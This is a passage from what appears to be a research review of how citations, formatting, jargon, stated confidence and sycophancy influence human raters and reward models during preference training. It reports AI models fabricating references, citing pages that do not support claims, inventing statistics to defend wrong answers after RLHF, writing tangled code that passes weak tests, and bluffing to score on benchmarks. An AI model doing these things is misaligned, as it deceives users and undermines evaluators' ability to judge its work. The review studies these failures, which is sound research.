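All four links look the same in the answer. A supporting page also doesn't make the claim true. It is the steel that corrodes, so the supporting page would be wrong too. Only the contradicting page would give the reader the correct information.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) separates failures of existence, where the cited source does not exist, from failures of faithfulness, where the source does not support what the answer attributes to it. Irrelevant and contradicting citations are both failures of faithfulness.

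In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) expected citations to raise trust even among readers who never opened them, because citations gave readers the chance to check an answer. They drew on the philosopher Annette Baier, who linked trusting someone to not monitoring them, as when a customer trusts a mechanic and doesn't watch the repair.

Trusting a published book's references without checking them is sensible, since other readers may check them and the author has a reputation to lose. But a chatbot usually writes an answer for one person, and if that person doesn't open the cited link, probably nobody will.

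### Trust in answers with valid and random links

In March 2024, Ding and colleagues recruited 303 people online. Each person typed ten questions on any subject and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Depending on their group, people saw zero, one or five citations per answer. Each citation appeared only as a small numeral after the text, and hovering over it showed the web address.

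Some participants got "valid" links, which were the top Google results for the text of the answer. Others got random links from earlier participants' questions. "Valid" therefore means that Google ranked the page highly for that text, not that anyone had confirmed that the page supported the answer.

People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them. Five citations did no better than one. Random links earned less trust than valid ones, although hardly anyone looked at them. Of the 1,976 answers with citations, people moved the mouse over a citation in 193, or just under 10%. Even this overstates the checking, because the mouse revealed only an address, and some of the movements may have been accidental. (People with five numerals on the screen triggered more of them than people with one.)

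Random and valid links looked the same until the mouse passed over them, so it is odd that the random ones lowered trust at all. Perhaps one bad link made people suspicious of later answers, since 42% of those shown citations checked a link at least once. The two groups may also have differed by chance. The main comparison of zero, one and five citations treats all of the roughly 3,000 ratings as independent, but each person supplied ten, and ratings from the same person tend to be similar, so the results look more certain than they are.

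Ding and colleagues write in their abstract that citations raised trust even when they were random. Their only direct comparison of random citations with no citations is limited to random links that people had looked at. Answers with those links averaged 7.55 for trust, and answers without citations averaged 7.73. The difference was not significant, and the reported figures imply a 95% interval for it from about −0.6 to +0.2 points.

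Another problem with this comparison is that people who trusted an answer less were more likely to look at its links, so the inspected answers may have seemed doubtful before anyone saw a link. Looking at a random link may cancel its benefit, but the result could equally be explained by sceptics looking more. The result also doesn't cover the much larger number of random links that nobody inspected, which matter most for the claim in the abstract.

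The experiment still gives some of the better evidence that citations affect ratings by changing beliefs about quality. Unlike a list, which can be neat or useful in itself, a bare citation number offers a reader little except the suggestion that the answer has a source. If it raises trust, it probably does so by making the answer seem more reliable. We don't know how much it changes that belief, because people rated "trust" rather than the chance that the answer was correct, and because they asked their own questions, so nobody knew how much trust each answer deserved.

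### Votes for supporting and irrelevant citations

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, studied votes instead of trust. In March 2025 they opened a section of Chatbot Arena for AI systems that search the web, and collected 12,652 votes within seven weeks. They analysed the votes with the same kind of formula as style control, adding citations to the features.

Part of the analysis required knowing what the cited pages contained. The researchers took 780 conversations, downloaded more than 20,000 web documents, and had a Gemini model split each answer into claims with their links. The model then labelled each page as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to the claim, and human experts checked some of the labels.

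The last column below gives the win rate that each weight implies for two equally good systems whose answers differ by one rescaled unit in that feature alone:

| Feature | Weight | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58.3% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55.2% |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 57.1% |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | 56.8% |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | – |

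Irrelevant citations carried almost as much weight with users as supporting ones. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users do not distinguish between the two and may respond to the mere presence of citations.

That may be right, but length could produce the same pattern. A long answer contains more claims, and so more citations of every kind. Voters favoured long answers, and Miroyan and colleagues mention no adjustment for length when they compare supporting with irrelevant citations. When LMSYS left length out of its formula, the weight for lists more than tripled. Supporting and irrelevant citations could have similar weights because both partly stand in for length. If so, length should have raised the weight for contradicting citations too. That weight might still be insignificant because voters noticed some of the contradictions, or because there were too few contradicting citations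 to detect an effect.

Similar weights also don't mean that one irrelevant citation counts as much as one supporting citation. If the rescaling follows LMSYS's method, it depends on ratios, so comparing four irrelevant citations with two gives the same initial difference as comparing twenty supporting citations with ten.

The labelling instructions reserved "irrelevant" for pages completely unrelated to the claim, but the examples researchers inspected under that label included tangential sources, invented connections and claims that departed only slightly from the page. A voter who opened the link for a claim of that last kind might reasonably have been satisfied with it.

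Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis correlational, and some other results suggest that voters did more than count links. With the number of citations held constant, links to programming sites, blogs and social media were associated with more votes, and links to Wikipedia with fewer. On a question about sports news, the rejected answer cited Wikipedia, while the preferred answer cited a news outlet with more recent information. Either voters looked at where the links led or they noticed that the answer was out of date.

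The weight for the number of citations also varied with the kind of request. It was largest for requests for analysis and not significant for requests for guidance, such as help with debugging, possibly because users can test a suggested fix more easily than a market analysis.

In another experiment in the same paper, Miroyan and colleagues tested web search without visible citations. On the ordinary chat site, they compared a Gemini model with search to the same model without it, and hid the inline citations so they would not influence votes. Overall, the version with search won 143 contests, lost 156 and tied 245, which is not a significant difference, but it did significantly better on factual questions. Some votes for answers with citations would therefore probably have gone the same way without the links, because the search had found better information.

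### Researchers who could consult the sources

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, got a different result with expert raters. They analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, a site where 102 researchers judged AI answers to scientific questions, and 169 from ResearchQA, made by 31 people described as PhD annotators. Both groups had access to the cited sources.

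They measured the diversity of an answer's citations by their entropy:

$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here p_i is the share of citations that go to source i. Eight citations spread evenly over four sources score 2. If five of the eight go to one source and the other three sources get one each, the score falls to 1.55. An answer that repeatedly cites a single source scores 0.

Their statistical model allows for differences between AI systems, subjects and types of question, and adjusts for the length of each answer and for how much content it has that its rival lacks. These are the estimated changes in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, when its advantage in one feature rises by one standard deviation:

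| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Mismatched references | – | −10.1 |
| Length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |

The researchers preferred fewer but more varied citations. In ResearchQA, they also penalised numbered citations that had no entry in the reference list, and entries that were not cited in the text.

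The penalty for mismatches is sensible, since a missing entry could mean that the model made the reference up. But a rater can spot a mismatch without opening any source, just as crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study could reliably identify refusals. Hou and colleagues also did not label citations as supporting or irrelevant, so their results are evidence about how many citations raters like, but not about whether these experts would have caught a real paper cited for something it does not contain.

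### Why the two groups of voters differ

Expertise is the most obvious explanation. A researcher may recognise a cited paper and know whether it belongs there, and may see a string of references as clutter when a lay reader would take it as a sign of diligence. But neither study compares experts with lay people on the same answers, and Hou and colleagues warn that experts can judge citations lazily.

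Access to the sources explains less than it seems to, because Search Arena's voters could also open the public web pages its links led to. Raters who had access may not have used it, and neither study reports how often they opened a source before voting.

Statistical adjustment probably accounts for part of the gap. Hou and colleagues controlled for length and content, and they also gave the SciArena pairs to four open AI models, which had no access to the sources. With the same adjustments, none of these models significantly favoured a larger number of citations, and two significantly disfavoured it. Expertise and access can't explain why AI judges that never saw the sources also failed to reward extra citations. (AI judges are a poor substitute for lay people, so this is only a hint.)

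The two studies also count different things. Because Hou and colleagues hold diversity fixed, their penalty for more citations falls mainly on citing the same sources repeatedly. Eight citations spread evenly over four sources are as diverse as one citation to each, so the extra four only raise the count. Miroyan and colleagues say they measured the number of cited sources. If they counted each source once, their preference for more citations may be closer to the researchers' preference for diversity than to its opposite.

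Voters in Search Arena who preferred more citations may have been choosing the better-researched answer, because the systems there differed in how much they retrieved. A version of Perplexity's Sonar Pro that took in more search results won 63.9% of its contests, against 57.6% for a version that took in fewer, and systems that took in more results also cited more sources. In SciArena, both models in a pair wrote from the same retrieved documents, so an answer with more citations did not have more retrieved material to draw on.

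Together, these differences are enough to explain the opposite results without assuming that expert raters are immune to citations. Lay voters prefer answers with more citations partly because those answers are longer and better researched. It is unclear how much of the preference remains after accounting for length and research, or how much of it comes from voters' beliefs about quality.

### AI judges and damaged reference lists

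Developers also use AI models to compare answers, so how these models treat bad references matters. Hou and colleagues damaged the reference list of one answer in each pair of ResearchQA answers, leaving its text unchanged. They changed the publication years, shuffled the words in the titles, or swapped the web addresses so that each title had another paper's link.

Changing the years or titles lowered the judges' preference for the damaged answer by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Swapping the link addresses lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for only two of the four judges. Yet a swapped address would send readers to the wrong paper, whereas they could still find the right one despite a wrong year.

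The judges also reacted more strongly to wrong years in the past than to years in the future, although no paper can have been published in the future. Their preferences evidently depended on what a reference list contained, but not in proportion to how badly the errors would mislead a reader. Training on such judgements would do little to teach a model to match links to the right titles.

### When sources expose wrong answers

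Sources help when people use them to check answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people that tested the effect of sources. According to *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026), clickable web sources for factual questions led people to rely more appropriately on correct answers and less on wrong ones.

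This is compatible with the finding that citations raise trust on average. Suppose readers accept 60% of wrong answers when there is no citation, and 70% when there is a citation they don't open. If they open a share c of the citations, and opening one exposes an error with probability e, the share of wrong answers they accept is

$$0.7\,(1 - e\,c)$$

Citations help if the share of citations readers open, multiplied by the share of errors the sources expose, is more than one seventh. If the sources expose every error, readers need to open more than about 14% of them for citations to help. If the sources expose half of the errors, readers need to open more than about 29%. If the sources expose fewer than one error in seven, citations do harm even if readers open every one.

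Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment looked at links in under 10% of answers, which would be too few under these assumptions. An irrelevant page may also expose few errors, unless the reader treats its irrelevance as a warning. The 60% and 70% figures are invented, but they show why citations can mislead casual readers while protecting careful ones.

Law and colleagues tested a more demanding form of citation in two experiments with 90 people each. The claims were about visitors to an online shop, for instance the share who put something in their basket. One group saw the claims alone, another saw them with the program code behind them and its output, and a third saw a panel with the steps of the analysis and their results. In the second experiment, four of the ten claims were wrong. People rated how accurate each claim seemed from −3 to +3, with these averages:

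| Shown with the claim | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Steps of the analysis | 2.79 | −2.17 |

People who saw only the claims could not tell the correct ones from the wrong ones, and rated the wrong ones slightly higher. Those who saw the analysis steps distinguished the two almost perfectly.

These "citations", however, differ greatly from ordinary references. The panel was already open, so people didn't have to decide whether to look. When a claim was wrong, both it and the conflicting figure appeared in red. So the experiment mainly shows that people believe a system when it points out an error.

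The group with the code is a better comparison for ordinary references. The code let people check a claim, but nothing was marked in red, so they had to find any mistake themselves. In two of the wrong claims, the program's output was right and the sentence misreported it, for example by giving a ratio of 1,844 as over 2,000. In the other two, the code left out a step, such as selecting only customers aged 45 to 70. People with the code rated wrong claims 2.4 points below correct ones, although more than half had little or no programming experience. So material that lets people check a claim can help even when it takes some effort to use, at least if it is already on the screen and their task is to judge accuracy.

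Exposing the errors made the system seem less reliable. People who saw the errors in red rated its overall reliability at 0.77, compared with 1.80 for people with the code. The no-citation group's rating of 1.37 did not differ significantly from either. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges similarly made people more accurate but less willing to use the system. A rater who votes for the system that seems more reliable could therefore vote against the one whose citations made its mistakes easiest to find.

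### How often references are fabricated

Language models that write references from memory still invent many of them. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, gave four models 144 academic questions under five sets of instructions, without web search, and obtained 17,443 references. A program then looked for each reference in two databases of scholarly work, Crossref and Semantic Scholar. These are the results for the plainest instructions, which asked for a paragraph with five references:

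| Model | Found | Judged fabricated | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 15.7% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 28.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 44.2% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 36.9% | 56.3% |

No model under any instructions had more than 47.5% of its references confirmed. A reference counted as unresolved if it partly matched a real work. The researchers checked 35 unresolved references by hand and found that 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and 15 remained uncertain. Applying those proportions to Claude Sonnet raises its share of fabricated references from 16% to about 37%.

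When models were told to cite only work from a given range of years, usually recent ones, the share of references that could be confirmed fell to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and 1.9% for GPT-4o. Yet at most 2.6% of any model's references were dated outside the range. Readers can see the dates, so the instruction made the reference lists look more suitable. But far fewer of the references existed, which made the lists less informative as a cue to quality.

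Earlier measurements also vary widely. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reviews a study by Walters and Wilder, who checked 636 references by hand and found that GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Many of the fabricated references combined real authors with nonexistent titles, which might have reassured readers who recognised the names. It also reviews a study by Linardon and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions, such as body dysmorphic disorder. Fabrication may therefore be most common on topics where readers are least able to notice it.

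These are all older models without search. For commercial models and "deep research" agents, which browse the web and write long reports, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses are fabricated. That is much lower, but the figures aren't directly comparable because a model can attach an invented address to a real article.

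A system that searches the web can still cite a real page that doesn't support its claim. The same paper cites an evaluation in which the share of citations that failed to support their claims ranged from 6% for Claude with search to 22% for OpenAI's Deep Research. With systems that search the web, unsupported claims with real links may be at least as common as invented links, though the two ranges come from different tests.

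All these rates describe finished models, so they don't show whether preference training made fabrication more or less common. Finding out requires comparing the same model before and after preference training.

### False references and irrelevant ones

A fabricated reference, such as the invented plumbing book, is a false statement, regardless of how neatly it is formatted or whether anyone believes it. Treating it as a matter of style, like bold type or bullet points, is therefore a mistake.

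None of the experiments above measured how fabricated references affect human votes. Ding and colleagues used real links. Miroyan and colleagues excluded conversations in which they could not retrieve a cited page, which would have removed most invented links from their comparison of supporting and irrelevant citations. Presumably an invented link is as persuasive as a real one until someone opens it, and is then more obviously bad than an irrelevant one, because no page loads.

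Developers can also look for fabricated references automatically, but the program that Zhao and colleagues used agreed with a human checker on only 75 of 100 references. When it classified a reference as real, it was right in 31 of 32 cases, but it left about a third of the sample unresolved.

A real but irrelevant source is harder to detect than a fabricated one, because checking that the source exists won't reveal the problem. A rater has to read the source and decide whether it supports the claim, and many cases fall in between. A page might describe corrosion between copper and zinc, report that copper corrodes in seawater, or support only the first half of a sentence. Two careful readers could disagree about any of these.

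No one can tell from an answer alone whether a citation is irrelevant or fabricated. A sentence with a link is misleading if the linked page doesn't contain the claim, but it reads the same as it would if the page did. A developer who compares the texts of two answers will see only that one has an added link. Most raters probably never open the page, so the link can lead them to believe wrongly that it supports the claim.

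## What preference training does with the cues

Raters' preference for lists or references affects a language model only after a reward model learns that preference and the language model is trained to score highly. Either step can change the preference. The reward model might give a feature more weight than the raters did, or reward one they disliked, and the language model might then use it far more often than any rater wanted.

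A preference is inherited if the reward model gives a feature about the same weight as people do, and added if extra weight arises in the reward model. Developers can in principle correct an added preference by making the reward model agree better with people, but this won't correct an inherited one, because people have it too.

### The same pairs for people and reward models

The simplest way to tell the two apart is to show people and reward models the same pairs of answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The researchers compared these two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both. In the jargon example, a plain sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure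 became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

The researchers made 100 pairs for each feature, collected three human judgements per pair and used the majority judgement. Crowdworkers judged most of the pairs and had to explain each choice in writing. The vagueness pairs concerned research on language technology, so the researchers judged those themselves, knowing what they were testing. Four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset, also scored the pairs.

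The table shows how often each side chose the version with more of the feature, and how often the two sides disagreed about a pair:

| Feature | People | Reward models | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | About the same as the models | 89.5% | 12.6% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | – |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | Over 50% |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | Slightly lower than people | 40.6% |
| Vagueness | Much lower than the models | About 61% | Over 50% |

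Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. People slightly preferred responses with less of these features, while the reward model showed a clear bias toward responses with more.

By this test, the preference for structure looks inherited, while those for length, jargon and vagueness look at least partly added. Sycophancy is less clear. People and reward models each chose the more agreeable answer about half the time, but often on different questions. The reward models disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. They had learnt roughly how often people prefer the agreeable answer, but not much about which questions they prefer it on.

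The reward models had not learnt the crowdworkers' preferences about jargon. They disagreed with the crowdworkers on more than half of the pairs, whereas two judges choosing independently, one picking the jargon 20.9% of the time and the other 47.5%, would disagree on about 49%.

The crowdworkers themselves rejected the jargon about four times in five, which is strong evidence that heavy technical vocabulary loses votes. The evidence is weaker for a single term like "dielectric union", because the rewrites used much more jargon than that and the questions came from ordinary Arena users. A rater may also think that the jargon came from an expert and still choose the answer they can read.

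Bharadwaj and colleagues also gave the pairs to three commercial chat models, which chose the more agreeable answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who uses such models in place of human raters could therefore introduce a preference for sycophancy into the training data before fitting any reward model.

### Where the preference for jargon came from

The gap between crowdworkers and reward models suggests that the models' preference for jargon arises partly in the models themselves, but their training data also favor jargon slightly. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the collection used to train all four reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time, compared with 65.5% for answers that were alone in having a list structure.

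So the raters behind the training data slightly favoured answers with jargon, and the crowdworkers in the experiment strongly rejected them. A reward model that copied the training data exactly, and had nothing but jargon to go on, would choose the jargon 54.4% of the time. The actual reward models chose it less often than that. They had moved away from the crowdworkers, but not beyond the people whose choices they learnt from. (The collection combines several data sets, and some of those choices may not have come from people at all.)

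This could happen without any rater being fooled. As with length in the simulation described earlier, jargon tends to come with good content, so the reward model may learn to partly reward the jargon itself. In the rewritten pairs, the content is nearly the same on both sides, so people have no reason to choose the jargon, but the reward model still rewards it. That counts as an added preference, even though it came from sensible votes.

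Alternatively, the original raters may have trusted the jargon, and the crowdworkers may have read more carefully because they had to justify each choice. In that case, the reward models learned to exploit the original raters' trust in jargon, and their preferences looked wrong to the crowdworkers, who didn't share that trust. The comparison cannot show which explanation is right because nobody asked the original raters what they believed.

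Training can magnify a preference even when the reward model reproduces it exactly. Lists win 65.5% of votes, which corresponds to a score advantage of 0.64, and jargon wins 54.4%, which corresponds to 0.18. Suppose a language model starts out equally likely to write an answer with or without each feature. By the formula for the ideal result of RLHF, after training at β = 3 it would write lists 87% of the time and jargon 63% of the time. Zhang and colleagues observed such growth in practice when lists doubled after three rounds of training, though they had biased their reward model on purpose.

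### Retraining on counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the preferences. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and kept the original winner labeled as the better one. They retrained the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these counterexamples per feature, in some cases mixed with ordinary pairs.

Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a standard benchmark for reward models hardly changed. The features did not all improve, however. These are the changes in percentage points:

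| Feature | How often the models chose it | Disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |

Disagreement rose for structure and sycophancy because the counterexamples always put the feature in the losing answer, so the reward model learns to score it lower. This helps if the model favored the feature more than people did. But the reward models already chose lists about as often as people did, and agreeable answers slightly less often, so scoring these features lower moved the models further from people's choices. With only 100 pairs per feature, both rises and the fall for length could be due to chance. The improvements for jargon and vagueness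 are larger than chance would easily explain.

The measure of success treats the crowdworkers' choices as correct, so it can't detect a bias they share. Suppose nine in ten people choose a list because it makes the answer look more reliable. A reward model that also chooses the list in those pairs appears to need no correction, and one that ignores lists looks worse. Counterexamples could remove the inherited preference for lists, as they removed much of the preference for jargon, but somebody would first have to decide that the people were wrong.

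### Confidence scores that raters never saw

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested stated confidence, a cue that was almost absent from the ratings. The researchers added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of benchmark answers and explained the 0-to-10 scale in the prompt. Each reward model compared two copies of the same answer, one with a random score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad. When the researchers gave the worse of two answers the high score and the better one the low score, the worse answer won much more often than it had without scores.

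Preference data generally contain no such scores, so raters can hardly have voted for them. The reward models may have generalised from votes on how answers were worded. Zhou and colleagues found that raters choose answers that express doubt less often than plain ones, and a reward model that has learnt to mark down "I'm not sure" could easily mark down a score of 2 as well. Leng and colleagues do not trace where the reward models' preference came from.

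Language models seem to learn to state high confidence during preference training. Leng and colleagues compared two open preference-trained models with their earlier versions on a test of common-sense questions. The earlier versions gave a range of confidence scores, while the trained ones gave mostly high scores. Comparing Llama 2 with a Cohere model, Hosking and colleagues also found a hint that RLHF makes answers sound more assertive.

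It is less clear that training made stated confidence a worse guide to accuracy. Leng and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. They write that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, but in their results for Llama 3 8B, the error fell in nine of twelve comparisons. For Mistral 7B, the changes were small and went in both directions.

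But calibration error can fall because a model gets more answers right, even if its confidence stays the same. On school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, training raised the Llama model's accuracy from 54.8% to 73.9%, and its calibration error fell from 0.437 to 0.257. A model with the same accuracy but constant 100% confidence would have had almost the same errors, 0.452 before training and 0.261 after. The Llama model's confidence was probably near 100% both before and after training, and the error fell because more of its answers were right.

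Leng and colleagues also retrained reward models on counterexamples in a way that avoids pushing confidence in only one direction. Every answer appeared with both a high and a low confidence score, and the reward model learnt to favour the high score on the winning answer and the low score on the losing one. On the common-sense questions, a Llama model trained with this corrected reward model had a calibration error of 0.121, compared with 0.173 after ordinary training. But the correction seems to have made the model less confident in all its answers, since its confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It scored 0.56 on this measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the ordinary model scored 0.58.

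This method also treats the answer raters voted for as the correct one. If they voted for a wrong answer because it sounded right, retraining makes the reward model favour high confidence in that answer.

### Showing the trained model's answers to new people

A reward score may rise only because the model has learned to exploit quirks in the reward model. To learn whether people respond to the same things, researchers have to show them the trained model's answers. Wen and colleagues did this in 2024 with the reading and programming tasks described earlier. Their models had only 7 billion parameters and are now well out of date, but the experiment is one of the few that measured people's beliefs about the correctness of answers produced before and after training.

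For the reading task they used two reward models. One had learnt from human judgements of arguments about similar passages, and the other from Arena votes. For programming, the reward was the crude rule based on the two easiest tests. Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. These are the changes in what the evaluators thought:

| Task and source of reward | Answers accepted as correct | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
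|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than random guessing. The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so they compare how convincing the two versions were when wrong. The evaluators weren't putting in less effort, since they spent as long on the reading answers written after training as on the earlier ones, and slightly longer on the programs.

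New evaluators accepted more answers after training, so training must have exploited more than quirks of the reward models. At least part of what the reward models had learnt to favour must also work on people. The evaluators reported whether they thought an answer was correct, not which answer they liked, so training affected what they believed.

In Wen and colleagues' study, the model invented evidence for its answers both before and after training. Before training, some of this evidence was nonsensical or unrelated to the answer, which made it easier to recognize as invented. After training, it was more convincing. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing. Wen and colleagues don't report whether the model invented evidence more often after training. The trained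 model also contradicted itself less when it defended a wrong answer, which made the error harder for readers to notice.

The programs became harder to read after training, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who could not follow a program had to rely on a few tests of their own, which incorrect programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues instead trained the models on actual correctness, the models got more answers right and their mistakes fooled people far less often.

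### The dispute over the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), examined the training code and found that it cut the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to 482 tokens. GPT-4o judged that in 86% to 88% of cases the remaining text lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the passage.

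The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could not detect whether its answers were correct. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, so it could raise its score only by arguing better for that letter.

They then gave both models the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before answering. The reward again came from a model trained on general human preferences. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it was about 50% after the original training.

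They also tried the newer model with the original cuts. Accuracy stayed close to guessing but did not fall as the reward rose, so by their definition there was no reward hacking. That definition is stricter than necessary, because Wen and colleagues' claim requires only that approval rises without a matching rise in correctness. Accuracy that stays near 50% while the reward climbs would also fit that claim.

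Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argue that cutting long inputs is common outside the largest companies. They also say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article.

The reply is somewhat convincing as a description of raters who cannot check. It fits the experiment less well, since the evaluators had the passage and three minutes to use it, and their judgements must have depended on it a little. The critics also point out that the original paper presents the training as standard practice but never mentions the missing passages.

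Given the critique, the experiment no longer shows that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading, because ordinary RLHF would give the models the text they were supposed to read. It still shows that people can end up accepting more wrong answers when nothing in the reward depends on correctness, since the flaw in the training code doesn't change what the participants reported. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, and they tested only the reading task with the general reward.

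The programming result is more reliable. About 30% of its problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. However, the reward came from two automatic tests, so the result is not evidence about what a reward model learns from votes.

### Confident errors without a deceived rater

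A language model's overconfidence does not necessarily come from raters. Ulmer and colleagues list the training data and the conversation as sources, alongside training for helpfulness. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces many confident errors to the way tests award points.

Errors begin with the base model, because some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, theory predicts that the base model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to respond "I don't know", but most tests don't reward that response.

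If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, a guess can never do worse than "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One says "I don't know" to the remaining 400 and scores 600. The other guesses and scores about 700, but makes about 300 confident mistakes. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks score answers this way. The tenth uses an AI judge, whose instructions may lead it to rate an honest "I don't know" below an answer with mistakes.

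They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t. A wrong answer would then cost t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" would score zero. For a model with probability p of being right, answering is worthwhile when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } p > t$$

With a threshold of one half, each mistake deducts one point. The guessing model's score falls from 700 to 400, and the honest model's stays at 600.

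The original scoring rewards bluffing even if nobody believes anything false. The marker has the correct answers and marks every wrong guess as wrong, yet still ranks the guessing model higher. A user who later reads the bluff may well believe it, but that belief didn't cause it. So a model's overconfident tone doesn't by itself show that confidence misled its raters. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) combines the two causes, arguing that reward models can encourage the same guessing if they score confidence above accuracy.

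Kalai and colleagues support their argument with a proof and a survey of benchmarks, but they didn't test experimentally whether new scoring rules would change a model. Developers don't necessarily train on these benchmarks, though they do use them to compare and advertise models. Kalai and colleagues also note that preference training has reduced some kinds of error, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, so its effect on accuracy is mixed.

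"Why Language Models Hallucinate" contrasts bluffing with a habit that is easier to fix. If a model opens too many answers with "Certainly", a developer can add one test that penalises the word, because dropping it barely changes the model's scores on other tests. But a model that stops guessing loses points on nearly all of those other tests.

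## Whether the two-way division holds

Kalai and colleagues' contrast between bluffing and a habit of saying "Certainly" resembles a more general argument, which uses the division into surface and belief exploits to predict what developers can repair:

1. Every exploit is either a surface exploit or a belief exploit.
2. Surface exploits yield once developers control for the feature, as style control does for lists.
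3. Belief exploits yield only to better-informed raters.
4. So easy repairs of surface exploits say little about the prospects for repairing belief exploits.

If sycophancy is a belief exploit, progress against wordiness and bold type is no reason to expect progress against sycophancy. None of the three premises is true as stated, though the conclusion may be true for other reasons.

### Cues that are both kinds at once

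The four cues contradict the first premise. A list or a hedge can sway a rater's vote through both taste and belief, and an irrelevant citation belongs to a different category depending on whether we classify cues by the text or by the rater. Heavy jargon did better with reward models than with crowdworkers, so the crowdworkers' tastes and beliefs cannot explain its higher score with the reward models.

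Whether a feature is a belief exploit also depends on the rater and the question.

Bluffing in a benchmark fits neither category well, because it deceives no marker and doesn't depend on length or layout.

Calling every exploit that doesn't work through belief a surface exploit would make the two-way division complete by definition, but it would group together problems that probably need different remedies, such as repeated rare tokens, a preference for bullet points and bluffing in tests.

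### Repairs that move the problem

Developers have had success controlling features. Zhang and colleagues reduced a reward model's preference for bold type from 89% to about 50%. More recently, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, changed how much each preference pair counts in training, according to its measured effect on benchmark errors. On test questions where style favours the wrong answer, their reward model's accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points, with no loss on the benchmark as a whole.

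Correcting a preference for length can go too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, using a wrong answer and short and long versions of a correct one, which averaged 171 and 477 words. An older reward model favoured the long version. Several newer ones, trained on data chosen to remove that preference, were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was long.

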